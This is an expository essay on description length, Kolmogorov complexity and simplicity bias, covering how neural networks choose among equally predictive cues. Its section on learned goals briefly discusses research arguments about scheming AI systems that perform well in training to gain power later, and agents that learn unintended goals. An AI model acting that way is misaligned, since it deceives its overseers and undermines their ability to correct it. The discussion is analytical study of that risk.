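# Description length and cue choice in neural networks: why the prediction is rarely tested directly

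## Description length, networks and competing cues: the background

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, but the examples often fit more than one rule. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tests which rule a network learns, using training images in which an object's colour, shape and size always vary together. The blue objects are all in class 3, the triangles all in class 2 and the small objects all in class 1, so a rule based on any one of these cues labels every training image correctly. The test set includes a combination absent from training, a small blue triangle. If the network outputs 3, it has used colour; 2 means it has used shape, and 1 means size.

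Networks use some of these options more than others. Scimeca and colleagues trained three quite different kinds of network, ten times each from different starting weights, and all three kinds relied most on colour. They favour the explanation that a network settles on the feature whose rule has the shortest description, in a sense that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and others made exact in the 1960s. Direct tests of that explanation are rare, though a few exist, including one from 2026. Such a test has to set features against each other and also compute a description length for each, and most experiments do only one of these.

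A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label, together with the rule that turns the feature into a label. Its predictiveness is the share of training examples on which the rule gives the right answer. In the coloured shapes, every cue deliberately has a predictiveness of 100 per cent, because a network's preference for a cue that was right 99 per cent of the time over one that was right 80 per cent of the time could be explained without simplicity. A competing-cue design like this one trains a network on data where two or more cues predict the label, then tests it on inputs where the cues disagree. Scimeca and colleagues score the test images once per cue, using the labels that cue would assign. With three classes, a network that always follows colour gets 100 per cent on the colour labels and 33 per cent on the shape labels, so no network can score perfectly on both.

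Ordinary test data cannot show which of several competing cues a network has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a network has to tell stars from moons. The stars always sit at the top right or bottom left of the image, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all solve the problem, and new images drawn in the same way fit all three rules equally well. The small fully connected network in the example had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the label. The paper adds that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, would have ruled out that solution. This is a problem for any explanation based on description length alone, because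 the rule "top right or bottom left means star" is equally long whichever network one trains.

Comparative psychologists call the same problem unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues describe a maze experiment in which rats seemed to tell colours apart but were actually smelling the paint. Machine-learning researchers often sort cues by whether people want the network to use them. For example, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, contrast a robust cue, such as the body of a car, with a spurious one, such as the highway behind it. Sorting cues by description length gives a different division, because the rule for the unwanted cue may be shorter or longer than the rule for the wanted one.

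### Kolmogorov complexity

Comparing the lengths of two rules takes a yardstick. Consider two strings of eighteen bits:

010101010101010101

011001011010110101

The first string is "01" repeated nine times. Describing a million repetitions would take barely more space, because only the number changes. The second string, an example from *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), has no evident pattern, and there may be no better way to describe it than to copy it out. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), quantifies this contrast. It is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints x and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop prints. The loop has a fixed length,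 and the number 10,000 adds about 14 bits. The digits of π look random but also have low complexity, because a short program can generate them indefinitely.

Few strings are simple. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so the share of n-bit strings with K below n − k is less than 2^(−k). For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

A description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule in a specified code, called the reference language. K is the smallest possible description length when the reference language is universal, which means it can express any computation, as Lisp, Java and Python can.

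The choice among universal languages looks like a serious source of arbitrariness, and the invariance theorem puts a limit on it. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

for every string x. The proof is short. Take the shortest Java program that prints x, and put in front of it a compiler, written in Lisp, that translates Java into Lisp. The two together form a Lisp program for x. It exceeds the Java program by the size of the compiler, and the compiler is the same whatever x is. Swapping the two languages gives the bound in the other direction.

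For long strings the constant hardly matters. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) grants that the constant between Lisp and Python may be large, but sets it aside for this reason. Kolmogorov, quoted in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), held that reasonable languages would fix the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* "with what amounts to uniqueness". The rules in experiments on networks are much shorter, and Grünwald and Vitányi write that for a single short string, a statement of the form K(a) = b "is not very meaningful". If changing the reference language can shift each K by C, it can shift the difference between two of them by as much as 2C, and so could reverse the order of two cues whose gap is smaller than that.

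K is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can compute it for every string. The obvious method would be to run every program, shortest first, until one prints x. But some programs never halt, and by Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem, no general procedure identifies them, so the search can stall on a short program that may never finish. A proof by contradiction rules out every other method too. Suppose some program did compute K for every string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. This second program needs only a fixed part plus about log₂ m bits to specify m. For a large enough m, it is far shorter than m bits, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than m bits can print. The first program therefore cannot exist. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*,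 proves the stronger result that no program gives the right value on any infinite set of strings. Individual values can still be found in some cases, especially for very small machines where researchers have worked out which programs halt.

We can still bound K(x) from above, because any program that prints x is at least K(x) long. Vitányi describes a mechanical way to improve the bound. The procedure runs all programs up to slightly more than the length of x for t steps each, records the length of the shortest that has printed x so far, then raises t and repeats. The recorded length never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point, that an explicit program gives a valid upper bound but there is in general no way to certify that it is the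 shortest. No computable procedure converges to K from below.

To establish that colour is simpler than shape, a researcher has to show that colour has a short program, which is easy, and that shape has none, which is impossible in general. The counting argument partly avoids this problem. A researcher who first fixes the reference language and then draws a rule by coin tosses can be almost certain that the rule's complexity is close to its full length, but can't prove it for that particular rule. Most studies instead use a computable stand-in for K, such as the size of a compressed file or Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new phrases in a string.

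### From weights to functions

K applies to strings, so applying it to a network requires a way to write the network's function as a string. This is easiest when the inputs are short rows of bits. Three input bits give eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and writing the output for each in order turns the function into a string of eight bits. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) uses the example 00101001, the function that outputs 1 only on 010, 100 and 111.

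Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output, with roughly two thousand weights in total. Seven bits give 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. The network could express almost all of them. The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights θ to the function f_θ that the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, since a small change to one weight usually changes none of the 128 outputs.

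Now draw the weights at random, as one does before training starts. The probability that the network computes the function f is the prior over functions, P(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write it as

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the distribution from which the weights come and the bracket equals 1 if the setting θ yields f and 0 otherwise. In plain terms, P(f) is the share of weight space that belongs to f. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated it by brute force: they drew up to ten billion settings and counted how often each 128-bit string turned up.

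The functions need not be equally likely. In the simplest network, with seven weights and no threshold, the output is 0 on every input exactly when all seven weights are negative. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, this has probability 1/128. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, prove that the functions with exactly 64 outputs of 1 also have a combined probability of 1/128. There are a great many such functions, so on average each is far less likely than the constant function. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that such cases reflect a general pattern, in which P(f) has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the complexity of f rises.

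A competing-cue design is easy to set up in this small setting. Let one cue be the first bit of the input and the other the majority among the last three bits. Written as strings of outputs, the first rule is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and the second is 00010111 repeated 16 times. The two rules agree on 64 of the 128 inputs. A network trained on those 64 can reach perfect accuracy with either rule, or with any other of the 2^64 functions that fit the same labels, and its outputs on the remaining 64 inputs show which function it learned. Nobody can list all possible photographs, so for image data Mingard, Rees and colleagues identify a function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of training and test examples.

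### Simplicity and learned goals

The question matters outside image classification because training can leave an AI system's goal ambiguous, just as it can leave the meaning of a label ambiguous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Arguments about which goal a system will learn often assume that training selects the simplest candidate. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines at length one such argument, about systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that very many goals would motivate this behaviour, so a training process that favours simplicity has many candidates among which to find a simple one. Carlsmith reports that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger measures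 simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, a measure closely related to K. Carlsmith doubts that the constant in the invariance theorem is harmless in this setting, prefers to count the parameters a network uses, and gives the simplicity argument little independent weight. The assumption still appears in later work. *Patterning* (2026) suggests that training may favour "go to the corner" over the intended "go to the cheese" because the first policy is simpler, though its notion of simplicity comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, rather than from program length. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) considers the more hopeful possibility that the simplest fit to slightly faulty human feedback is the behaviour people wanted, and cites Valle Pérez and colleagues in support.

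Both the worry and the hope rest on the claim that, when two cues are equally predictive, the difference in their description lengths predicts which one a network adopts. Experimenters can test this with much simpler material than goals, such as coloured triangles or rows of seven bits, if they fix the reference language for measuring description length in advance.

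## What the theory predicts about two cues

When two cues predict the labels equally well, there are two reasons to expect a network to learn the one with the shorter description, though neither guarantees that it will. The first is that random weights tend to give simple functions, so among the functions that fit the training data, a simple one should turn up more often. The second is that learning can be treated as compression, in which the network settles on the cue that gives the shortest total description of the labels.

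### The coding theorem and the simplicity-bias bound

Take a universal computer and feed it coin tosses in place of a program. Let P(x) be the probability that the tosses happen to form a program that prints x and halts. Theorists add the requirement that no valid program is the beginning of another, so that a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs for x raise the probability further, and in 1974 Leonid Levin, following earlier work by Ray Solomonoff, proved that they raise it by no more than a constant factor. The result is the coding theorem:

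2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c),

where c does not depend on x. A string with a complexity of 20 bits is thus about a thousand times as likely as one with 30 bits, give or take the constant factor.

A network's weights are not a program for a universal computer. Every setting of the weights yields a function after a fixed amount of calculation, and many things that a universal computer can do are out of reach. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker theorem for maps of this kind. Let g be such a map, with n the size of its input space, and draw its inputs at random. Given g and n, a short program can run g on every input and tabulate how often each output occurs. From the table it can build a code in which an output with probability P(x) has a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. The codeword and the short program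 together describe x, so

K(x | g, n) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + c,

where the bar means that g and n come free of charge. An output that occurs once in a thousand draws therefore has a description of about ten bits plus a constant. Turned round, the inequality is an upper limit on probability, P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | g, n)+c).

A likely output has a short codeword, so it must be simple. The converse does not follow, because a simple output may get its short description from a program unrelated to the table, and such an output can be arbitrarily rare.

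To get a formula that they could use, Dingle and colleagues replaced K with a computable stand-in K̃ and let two constants absorb the rest. The simplicity-bias bound is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b).

(They write −b where later papers on networks write +b, which only changes the sign of the constant.) They expect it to hold approximately under five conditions:

1. The map is simple, in that g and n take far fewer bits to describe than a typical output.
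2. There are far more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can claim many more inputs than others.
3. The number of outputs is large.
4. The map is nonlinear, since a linear map favours no output over another.
5. The map does not produce many outputs that look random but come from short programs, as the digits of π do. A compressor would wrongly rate these as complex.

Dingle and colleagues tested a case where the first condition fails. They multiplied strings of 32 bits by a matrix of randomly chosen 1s and −1s and thresholded the result, much as one layer of a network does. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler than the rare ones, because which outputs came up depended on the details of the matrix. When they used a matrix with a simple, repetitive pattern, simpler outputs were more common.

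Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all five conditions. The parameter-function map can be described briefly as reading in the weights, placing them in the architecture and evaluating the network on every input. They estimate that the length of this description grows logarithmically with the number of input bits, whereas the table of a function's outputs doubles in length with each extra bit. They consider the fifth condition the least understood, and they support it by observing that none of the probable functions in their samples had high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

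We can be sure of the first condition only for large inputs, though. With seven input bits, a typical function takes 128 bits to describe, the size of sixteen characters of ordinary text, and few programs that build and run a neural network are that short. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation depends on large outputs, and they are surprised that the bound works so well for smaller ones. For small networks, then, the bound is an empirical regularity that theory suggested but has not proved.

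### From prior odds to the odds after training

Let S be the training set, and suppose that two functions f₁ and f₂, one for each cue, both reproduce every label in it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a function f once we know that the network fits S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

A function either reproduces all the training labels or fails to, so P(S | f) is 1 or 0. For every function that fits, this leaves P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit. Dividing the expression for f₁ by the one for f₂ removes P(S):

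P(f₁ | S) / P(f₂ | S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂).

Suppose random weights produce the first-bit rule a thousand times as often as the majority rule. Then the first-bit rule is also a thousand times as common among random networks that label all 64 training inputs correctly. Adding training examples on which the two cues agree should therefore not change the odds between the two rules, which is easy to check.

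A cue can be more probable than its rival and still be improbable overall, because 2^64 functions fit the same labels. Mingard and colleagues point out that the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so before training the complex functions are together about as probable as the simple ones. The training data rule out most of the complex functions, because a function unrelated to the cues matches 64 given labels with probability 2^(−64). If every function had a prior probability near 2^(−K), all the patternless functions that fit would have a total prior probability of roughly 2^(−64), far less than that of a single rule of 21 or even 49 bits. The serious rivals to the two cues would be other structured rules, perhaps ones that the experimenter never thought of.

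The last step concerns training. Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a few examples. It does not draw random weights until one set fits. Valle Pérez and colleagues nevertheless informally assume that it "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", where the region is all the weight settings that fit every training label. Later comparisons by Mingard and colleagues and others found rough agreement between trained networks and random ones that fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues had doubts about their assumption. The weights of their trained networks varied much less than the random weights in their calculations, and they suggested that gradient descent may favour flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error.

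How much this matters depends on the odds. If one cue's function is a hundred million times as probable as the other's, training would have to distort the proportions enormously to reverse the preference. If it is only ten times as probable, a modest tendency to find the less probable function sooner would be enough.

### Why a lower complexity does not settle the odds

Suppose the Lempel-Ziv measure assigns 21 bits to one cue's rule and 49 bits to the other's, with a = 1 and b = 0. The bound then limits the probability of the first function to 2^(−21), about one in two million, and that of the second to 2^(−49). The first limit is 2^28, or about 270 million, times the second. If both functions are as probable as the bound allows, the network almost always uses the first cue. But the bound also allows the first function to have a probability of 2^(−61), 40 bits below its limit, while the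 second is at its limit. The odds would then be 2^12, about four thousand to one, in favour of the more complex cue.

Simple but improbable outputs are common in practice. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) compares two symmetric folds of a short RNA molecule. Both have an estimated complexity of 21.4 bits, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other, because the rarer fold needs isolated chemical bonds that seldom form.

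They give a similar case for a perceptron, a one-layer network that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold. One function outputs 1 only on the inputs 1000000 and 0100000. Another outputs 1 only on 1000000 and 0111111. The two have similar complexity, but random weights are much less likely to produce the second. The input 0111111 shares 1s with many other inputs, so its weighted total tends to rise and fall with theirs, and it rarely passes the threshold without some of them passing too. The difference comes from the geometry of the inputs, which a count of repeated phrases in the output string does not measure.

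The simple outputs that are rare differ from map to map. Finite state transducers, machines with a fixed amount of memory, seldom print a long run of zeros followed by an equally long run of ones, because that requires counting. This pattern is the first-bit rule from the seven-bit example, and a neural network produces it whenever the weight on the first bit is large enough to override the rest.

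Dingle and colleagues proved a kind of lower bound on the probabilities in the 2020 paper. An output far below its ceiling can come only from unusually simple inputs, which are scarce. Outputs at least Δ bits below their ceilings therefore have a combined probability of no more than about 2^(−Δ+1). For Δ = 10 this is 0.2 per cent, up to the usual constant, so a function drawn at random will nearly always be within ten bits of its ceiling.

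This floor is of limited help with cues. It covers functions that random weights typically produce, and an experimenter's cue is not one of those, because it was chosen for being easy to describe or draw. The guarantee also weakens after training. Among functions that fit S, the share lying at least Δ bits low can be as large as 2^(−Δ+1)/P(S). If random weights fit the training labels once in a million draws, or 2^(−20), this limit is at least 100 per cent until Δ passes 21.

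In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more likely. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four maps, none of them a neural network, and guessed that the simpler output was more likely, tossing a coin for ties. The guess was right 78 to 82 per cent of the time when random inputs generated the pairs, and 63 to 80 per cent of the time when they picked uniformly from the observed outputs. The 63 per cent came from the only map they had sampled thoroughly, and they expect the other uniform figures to be somewhat too high. Neither way of sampling matches hand-picking a pair of cues, but a rule that beats chance by 13 to 32 percentage points is still useful across many pairs of cues, though it is weak evidence about any one pair.

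The constants add further uncertainty. The constant b cancels in the ratio of two ceilings, but a multiplies the difference in complexity. Dingle, Camargo and Louis estimate a as log₂ of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest value of K̃, and set b to 0 or fit it to a small sample. For one map their estimate of a failed, so they fitted a as well. In four of their other maps a ranged from 0.13 to 0.60. At those values the 28-bit gap in the example puts the ceilings a factor of about 12 to 114,000 apart, instead of 270 million. The order of the two cues stays the same, but the gap may be small enough for training to reverse.

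Another difficulty is that the bound applies to a single function, while a cue corresponds to a class of functions. In the seven-bit example, an experimenter would surely say that a network had learned the first-bit rule if it followed that rule on 60 of the 64 test inputs. Allowing up to four exceptions admits 679,121 different functions. Comparing two cues therefore requires the odds between the total probabilities of their classes, but the complexity of each exact rule gives an upper bound on the probability of only one function in its class.

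If the full coding theorem held, this would do little harm. Naming four exceptions out of 64 takes about 19 bits, so each such variant would be about 2^19 times less probable than the exact rule, and there are about 2^19 of them. Together, they would increase the probability of both classes by roughly the same proportion. But if we have only an upper bound on probability, one class could have many probable variants and the other hardly any.

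### The two-part code

The second argument does without random weights. It comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply it to the choice between features. Imagine sending the labels of N training examples to someone who already has the inputs. A two-part code first states a model, then uses the model's predictions to encode the labels. A label to which the model gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for an even guess and 0.014 bits for a correct prediction made with 99 per cent confidence. On average,

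total cost = L + N × ℓ,

where L is the number of bits that state the model and ℓ is the average number of bits per label, also called the loss per example. Marty and colleagues idealise a neural network as a learner that finds the model with the lowest total.

If two cues are equally predictive, N × ℓ is the same for both and only L matters. The cue with the shorter rule wins at every size of training set. When predictiveness differs, the answer depends on N. Let cue 1 have the shorter rule and cue 2 the better predictions. Their totals are equal at

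N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

Suppose the rule for cue 2 takes 2,000 more bits than the rule for cue 1 but saves 0.1 bit per example, roughly the difference between a cue that is right 97 per cent of the time and one that is right 99 per cent. Then N* = 2,000/0.1 = 20,000. The simpler cue gives the shorter total below 20,000 examples, and the more accurate cue does above that. A competing-cue experiment with slightly unequal cues could therefore give opposite results at two training-set sizes, even if the complexity of both cues stays the same.

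With three candidate models, the preferred one can change twice as the amount of data grows. Marty and colleagues describe a bird classifier that might use the background of the photograph, the bird's anatomy, or everything in the image, including clues to where the photograph was taken. The model that uses the background is the simplest to describe, and the one that uses everything is the most accurate. A network that minimized total description length would use the background when data are scarce, anatomy over a middle range, and the clues to location once data are plentiful. More data would therefore make it more reliable in new places at first, but eventually less reliable.

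A code that describes a model in L bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−L) for that model, but the two arguments still predict different results over repeated training runs. If one rule is three bits shorter than the other and probabilities follow 2^(−L) exactly, the odds are eight to one in favor of the shorter rule, and about one run in nine should end with the longer one. An ideal compressor picks the shorter rule every time. Training the same network from many starting points would distinguish these predictions, at least for cues whose descriptions are close in length.

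The two-part code does not settle which reference language L is measured in. Marty and colleagues note that the length depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have knowledge of the task built into its basic operations. A convolutional network, for example, may need few bits for a rule about texture that would be long in Python. Measuring L with the learner itself makes the prediction more likely to succeed but less informative, because if "short" just means "easy for this network to learn", we would expect the network to learn the shorter rule anyway.

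The formula also leaves out the effort of training. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained plain fully connected networks and Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parity features. With these features, the label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain hidden positions is odd or even. The Transformers coped better with noisy features and the plain networks with complex ones, provided they had enough data. When the number of training steps was fixed, more distinct examples sometimes lowered the Transformers' accuracy, because they learned more slowly. In the two-part code, by contrast, more examples can only help the more predictive of two cues. If training stops early, a network may never learn the cue that the formula favours.

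### Weight decay as a description length

A theorem from May 2026 would connect the model bits to weight decay, a common addition to training that engineers already control. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the network minimises its error plus a multiple of the sum of its squared weights. This total has the same form as the two-part code, with the error in place of the data bits and the penalty in place of the model bits. *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that the penalty corresponds to the model bits in one idealised kind of network.

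The networks in question are looped: a single block of layers runs again and again on its own output, starting from all zeros, and emits bits until it halts. They also have fixed precision, which means that each weight comes from a finite set of values, such as −1, 0 and 1. Let W(s) be the smallest number of non-zero weights with which such a network can output the string s. Then

W(s) ≤ K(s) + c₁ and K(s) ≤ c₂ W(s) log₂ W(s) + c₂,

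where the constants depend on the architecture, the precision and the reference language but not on s.

The proof of the first inequality uses a looped network of fixed size that can simulate a universal computer. Loading a program into this network takes one extra weight per bit of the program. To prove the second inequality, Musat lists the value and position of each non-zero weight in the network. Each position takes a number of bits proportional to log₂ W(s). The list, together with a fixed program that reads it and runs the network, is a program for s. The logarithm reflects real storage capacity, because a network can store information in the positions of its weights as well as in their values.

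The step from counting weights to penalising their size depends on fixed precision. If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the sum of squares equals the number of non-zero weights. If weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, the sum can be up to 16,129 times that number, a large but constant factor. Without a limit on precision, the theorem fails because a single small weight with endless digits could store any amount of information.

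If the rules for two cues are written as strings of outputs and both strings fit the training labels, the theorem suggests that a looped network with the smallest possible penalty would tend to output the string with the shorter program. Weight decay would then push networks towards the shorter rule. A stronger penalty would give model bits more weight relative to errors, as a smaller training set does in the two-part code.

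The two inequalities alone determine which rule needs fewer weights only when the rules differ greatly in complexity. If we ignore the constants, a rule with a complexity of 1,000 bits needs at most 1,000 weights, but a rival is certain to need more than that only if its complexity exceeds about 10,000 bits. This gap would shrink if any program, and not only certain strings, could be packed efficiently into the positions of the weights, but the order would still be undetermined for rules that are close in length.

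Musat notes that the theorem describes the smallest network that outputs a string, and that gradient descent may not find it. Ordinary image classifiers are not looped and they take inputs, so the proof would need adapting to cover them. The paper reports no experiments. Musat also expects the constants to be large for realistic universal machines, which rules out predictions at small scales. One constant includes the size of an entire network that simulates a universal computer, which would almost certainly exceed the 21 and 49 bits of the example above.

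## What Lempel-Ziv complexity and other stand-ins measure

Research on networks' simplicity bias usually uses Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in for K. Researchers compute it from a string of the function's outputs. For a function of seven input bits, the string lists the 128 outputs in numerical order of the inputs, from 0000000 to 1111111. The score depends on how much of the string can be built by copying earlier parts of it.

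### Counting phrases

Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published the method in 1976. It reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) describes each step as finding the longest match with the text so far and extending it by one new symbol. A match may overlap the text it copies, so after a single 0, one phrase can cover a long run of further zeros, each copied from the one before. If the string ends in the middle of a match, the unfinished phrase still counts.

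The score counts log₂ n bits for each phrase, where n is the length of the string, which is enough to specify where the copy starts. A decoder would also need the length of the copy and the new symbol. The score therefore only approximates a description length and, unlike the length of an explicit program, is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on K.

Most work on networks uses the version from Dingle, Camargo and Louis:

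K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2,

where N is the number of phrases. Strings of all 0s or all 1s are an exception and score log₂ n. The ordinary count would give 128 zeros two phrases and 14 bits, although a program that prints them needs little more than the number 128, which takes about 7. Dingle and colleagues average the forward and backward counts because this allows more distinct values, so fewer strings tie.

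### The order of the inputs

The first-bit rule gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. The first phrase is the opening 0, the second is the other 63 zeros and the first 1, and the third is the remaining ones. Reading the string backwards also gives three phrases, so the score is 3 × 7 = 21 bits.

Now take the rule "output the fourth bit". Its string alternates eight zeros with eight ones, and it parses as

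0 · 00000001 · 11111110 · (the remaining 111 symbols).

The last phrase is so long because the string repeats every 16 symbols. There are four phrases in either direction, which makes 28 bits.

The first-bit and fourth-bit rules have the same probability P(f) in a random fully connected network if all the first-layer weights come from the same distribution. Every input feeds every first-layer unit, so swapping the first and fourth inputs swaps the two rules and leaves all probabilities unchanged. In 2019, Mingard and colleagues found that the string 0101…, which is the rule "output the last bit", was among a perceptron's most probable functions with 64 ones, together with its versions under reordered inputs. Yet the Lempel-Ziv complexity is 21 for the first-bit and last-bit rules and 28 for the five in between. With a = 1, the simplicity-bias bound therefore gives the first-bit rule an upper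 limit 128 times higher than the fourth-bit rule's, although the two rules are equally probable.

The score can also rank two rules in the wrong order. "Output 1 if the first two bits are both 1" gives 96 zeros and then 32 ones. That is three phrases, or 21 bits, so a rule that combines two bits counts as simpler than one that copies the fourth bit.

Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the string depends on the order of the inputs, "which is not a feature of the function itself", but argue that the effect is negligible for simple orders such as the numerical one. For K this is nearly right, because there are 5,040 ways to order seven input bits, so specifying one takes about 12 bits plus a short fixed program. A shift of that size hardly shows on a graph where probabilities span dozens of orders of magnitude, but it could account for the whole difference between two cues that score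 21 and 28.

Less natural orders distort the score more. Randomly shuffling the 128 inputs turns the string for the first-bit rule into a jumble of 64 zeros and 64 ones, which will typically score well over 100 bits. In their 2023 paper, Mingard and colleagues answer that a complicated order would not capture the true complexity, because specifying the order also takes bits. There are 128! possible orders, so a typical shuffle takes log₂(128!) ≈ 716 bits to state, far more than the 128 bits of the string itself. This is a good objection to random shuffles, but many other orders are as easy to state as the numerical one and can give quite different scores.

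### Short programs with high scores

Parity shows how different. The parity rule outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd, and a program for it only has to add up the bits and take the remainder after dividing by 2. With four input bits, its string is 0110100110010110, which parses as

0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1100 · 1011 · 0.

The string reads the same backwards, so the score is 7 × log₂ 16 = 28 bits, which is more than the 16 bits needed to copy out the string.

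Such scores are common for short strings. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) reports that random strings often score much more than their own length, and rescales the values to run from zero to the number of bits needed to specify one of the possible outputs. The rescaling is linear, so it cannot change which of two strings scores lower. Mingard and colleagues also see problems at 16 and 32 bits, and add that the measure stretches the top of the range. Researchers still use the measure at these lengths. In *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026), Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues rank network designs by the scores of 32-bit strings, and say they chose the five-bit input length arbitrarily.

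With seven input bits, parity has 13 phrases and scores 91 bits. This is less than the string's length of 128 but more than four times the score of the first-bit rule. Gray code is a standard order in which each input differs from the one before it in a single bit. If the same inputs are listed in this order, the parity changes at every step, so the string is 0101… and the score drops to 21. The first-bit rule also scores 21 in this order. Gray code takes one line of code to generate, so it can't be rejected for taking too long to describe.

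The ranking by Lempel-Ziv score may still be better for predicting what networks do. Mingard and colleagues included parity among their test functions because researchers think that networks have trouble learning it, and a score of 91 bits fits that reputation. But in that case the stand-in predicts well, and K may not. If a network avoided parity in favour of a rule with a longer program, the result would count as support for the simplicity explanation in a study that used Lempel-Ziv scores, but as evidence against it in one that used program length.

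Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge related limits. The parse finds no repetition in pseudorandom strings such as the digits of π, and they say that knowing when to rely on computable approximations to K is "a deep problem". They also note that strings can reach the maximum score without being random. Their networks generalised better on some functions with maximal scores than on truly random ones, and they infer that the networks' bias captures a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv does. If so, we should trust low scores more than high ones, because a low score reflects real repetition, but a string with a high score may have some other kind of regularity.

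### Other measures of the same functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried measures that do not count phrases:

- **Entropy** depends only on the share p of inputs with output 1. It equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 when the outputs split evenly.
- **Boolean expression size** is the number of operations in a small logical formula for the function. They used a standard algorithm that looks for a short formula made of ANDs joined by ORs.
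- **Critical sample ratio** is the share of inputs that have a neighbour with a different output, where a neighbour differs in one bit.
- **Generalisation complexity** builds on sensitivity, the average number of single input bits whose flip changes the output, and adds a similar term for flips of two bits.

The table applies several of these stand-ins to five rules with seven input bits. The operations column counts ANDs and ORs but not NOTs. The last column gives the length of a short Python expression for each rule, where `x` is the list of input bits. For example, parity is `sum(x)%2`.

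| Rule | Lempel-Ziv (bits) | Entropy | Operations | Critical sample ratio | Sensitivity | Python (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 21 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth bit | 28 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| First two bits both 1 | 21 | 0.81 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 9 |
| Majority of last three bits | 35 | 1 | 5 | 75% | 1.5 | 12 |
| Parity of all seven bits | 91 | 1 | 447 | 100% | 7 | 8 |

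The first bit, parity and every other function with 64 ones have the same entropy. Valle Pérez and colleagues call entropy a weak measure, and when they held it at 1, networks still made more errors on functions with higher Lempel-Ziv scores.

Expression size has an advantage over Lempel-Ziv because it does not depend on the order of the inputs, so the first and fourth bits tie, as they should. But it depends heavily on which operations are permitted. Parity written with ANDs and ORs in the form above needs 64 groups of seven terms, which takes 384 ANDs and 63 ORs. It needs only six operations if the language also includes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. In their 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues define the measure as the number of two-input operations in the shortest formula, which leaves open which operations to permit. This is a small-scale version of the reference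 language problem, since allowing one extra operation moves parity from far above the majority rule to roughly level with it.

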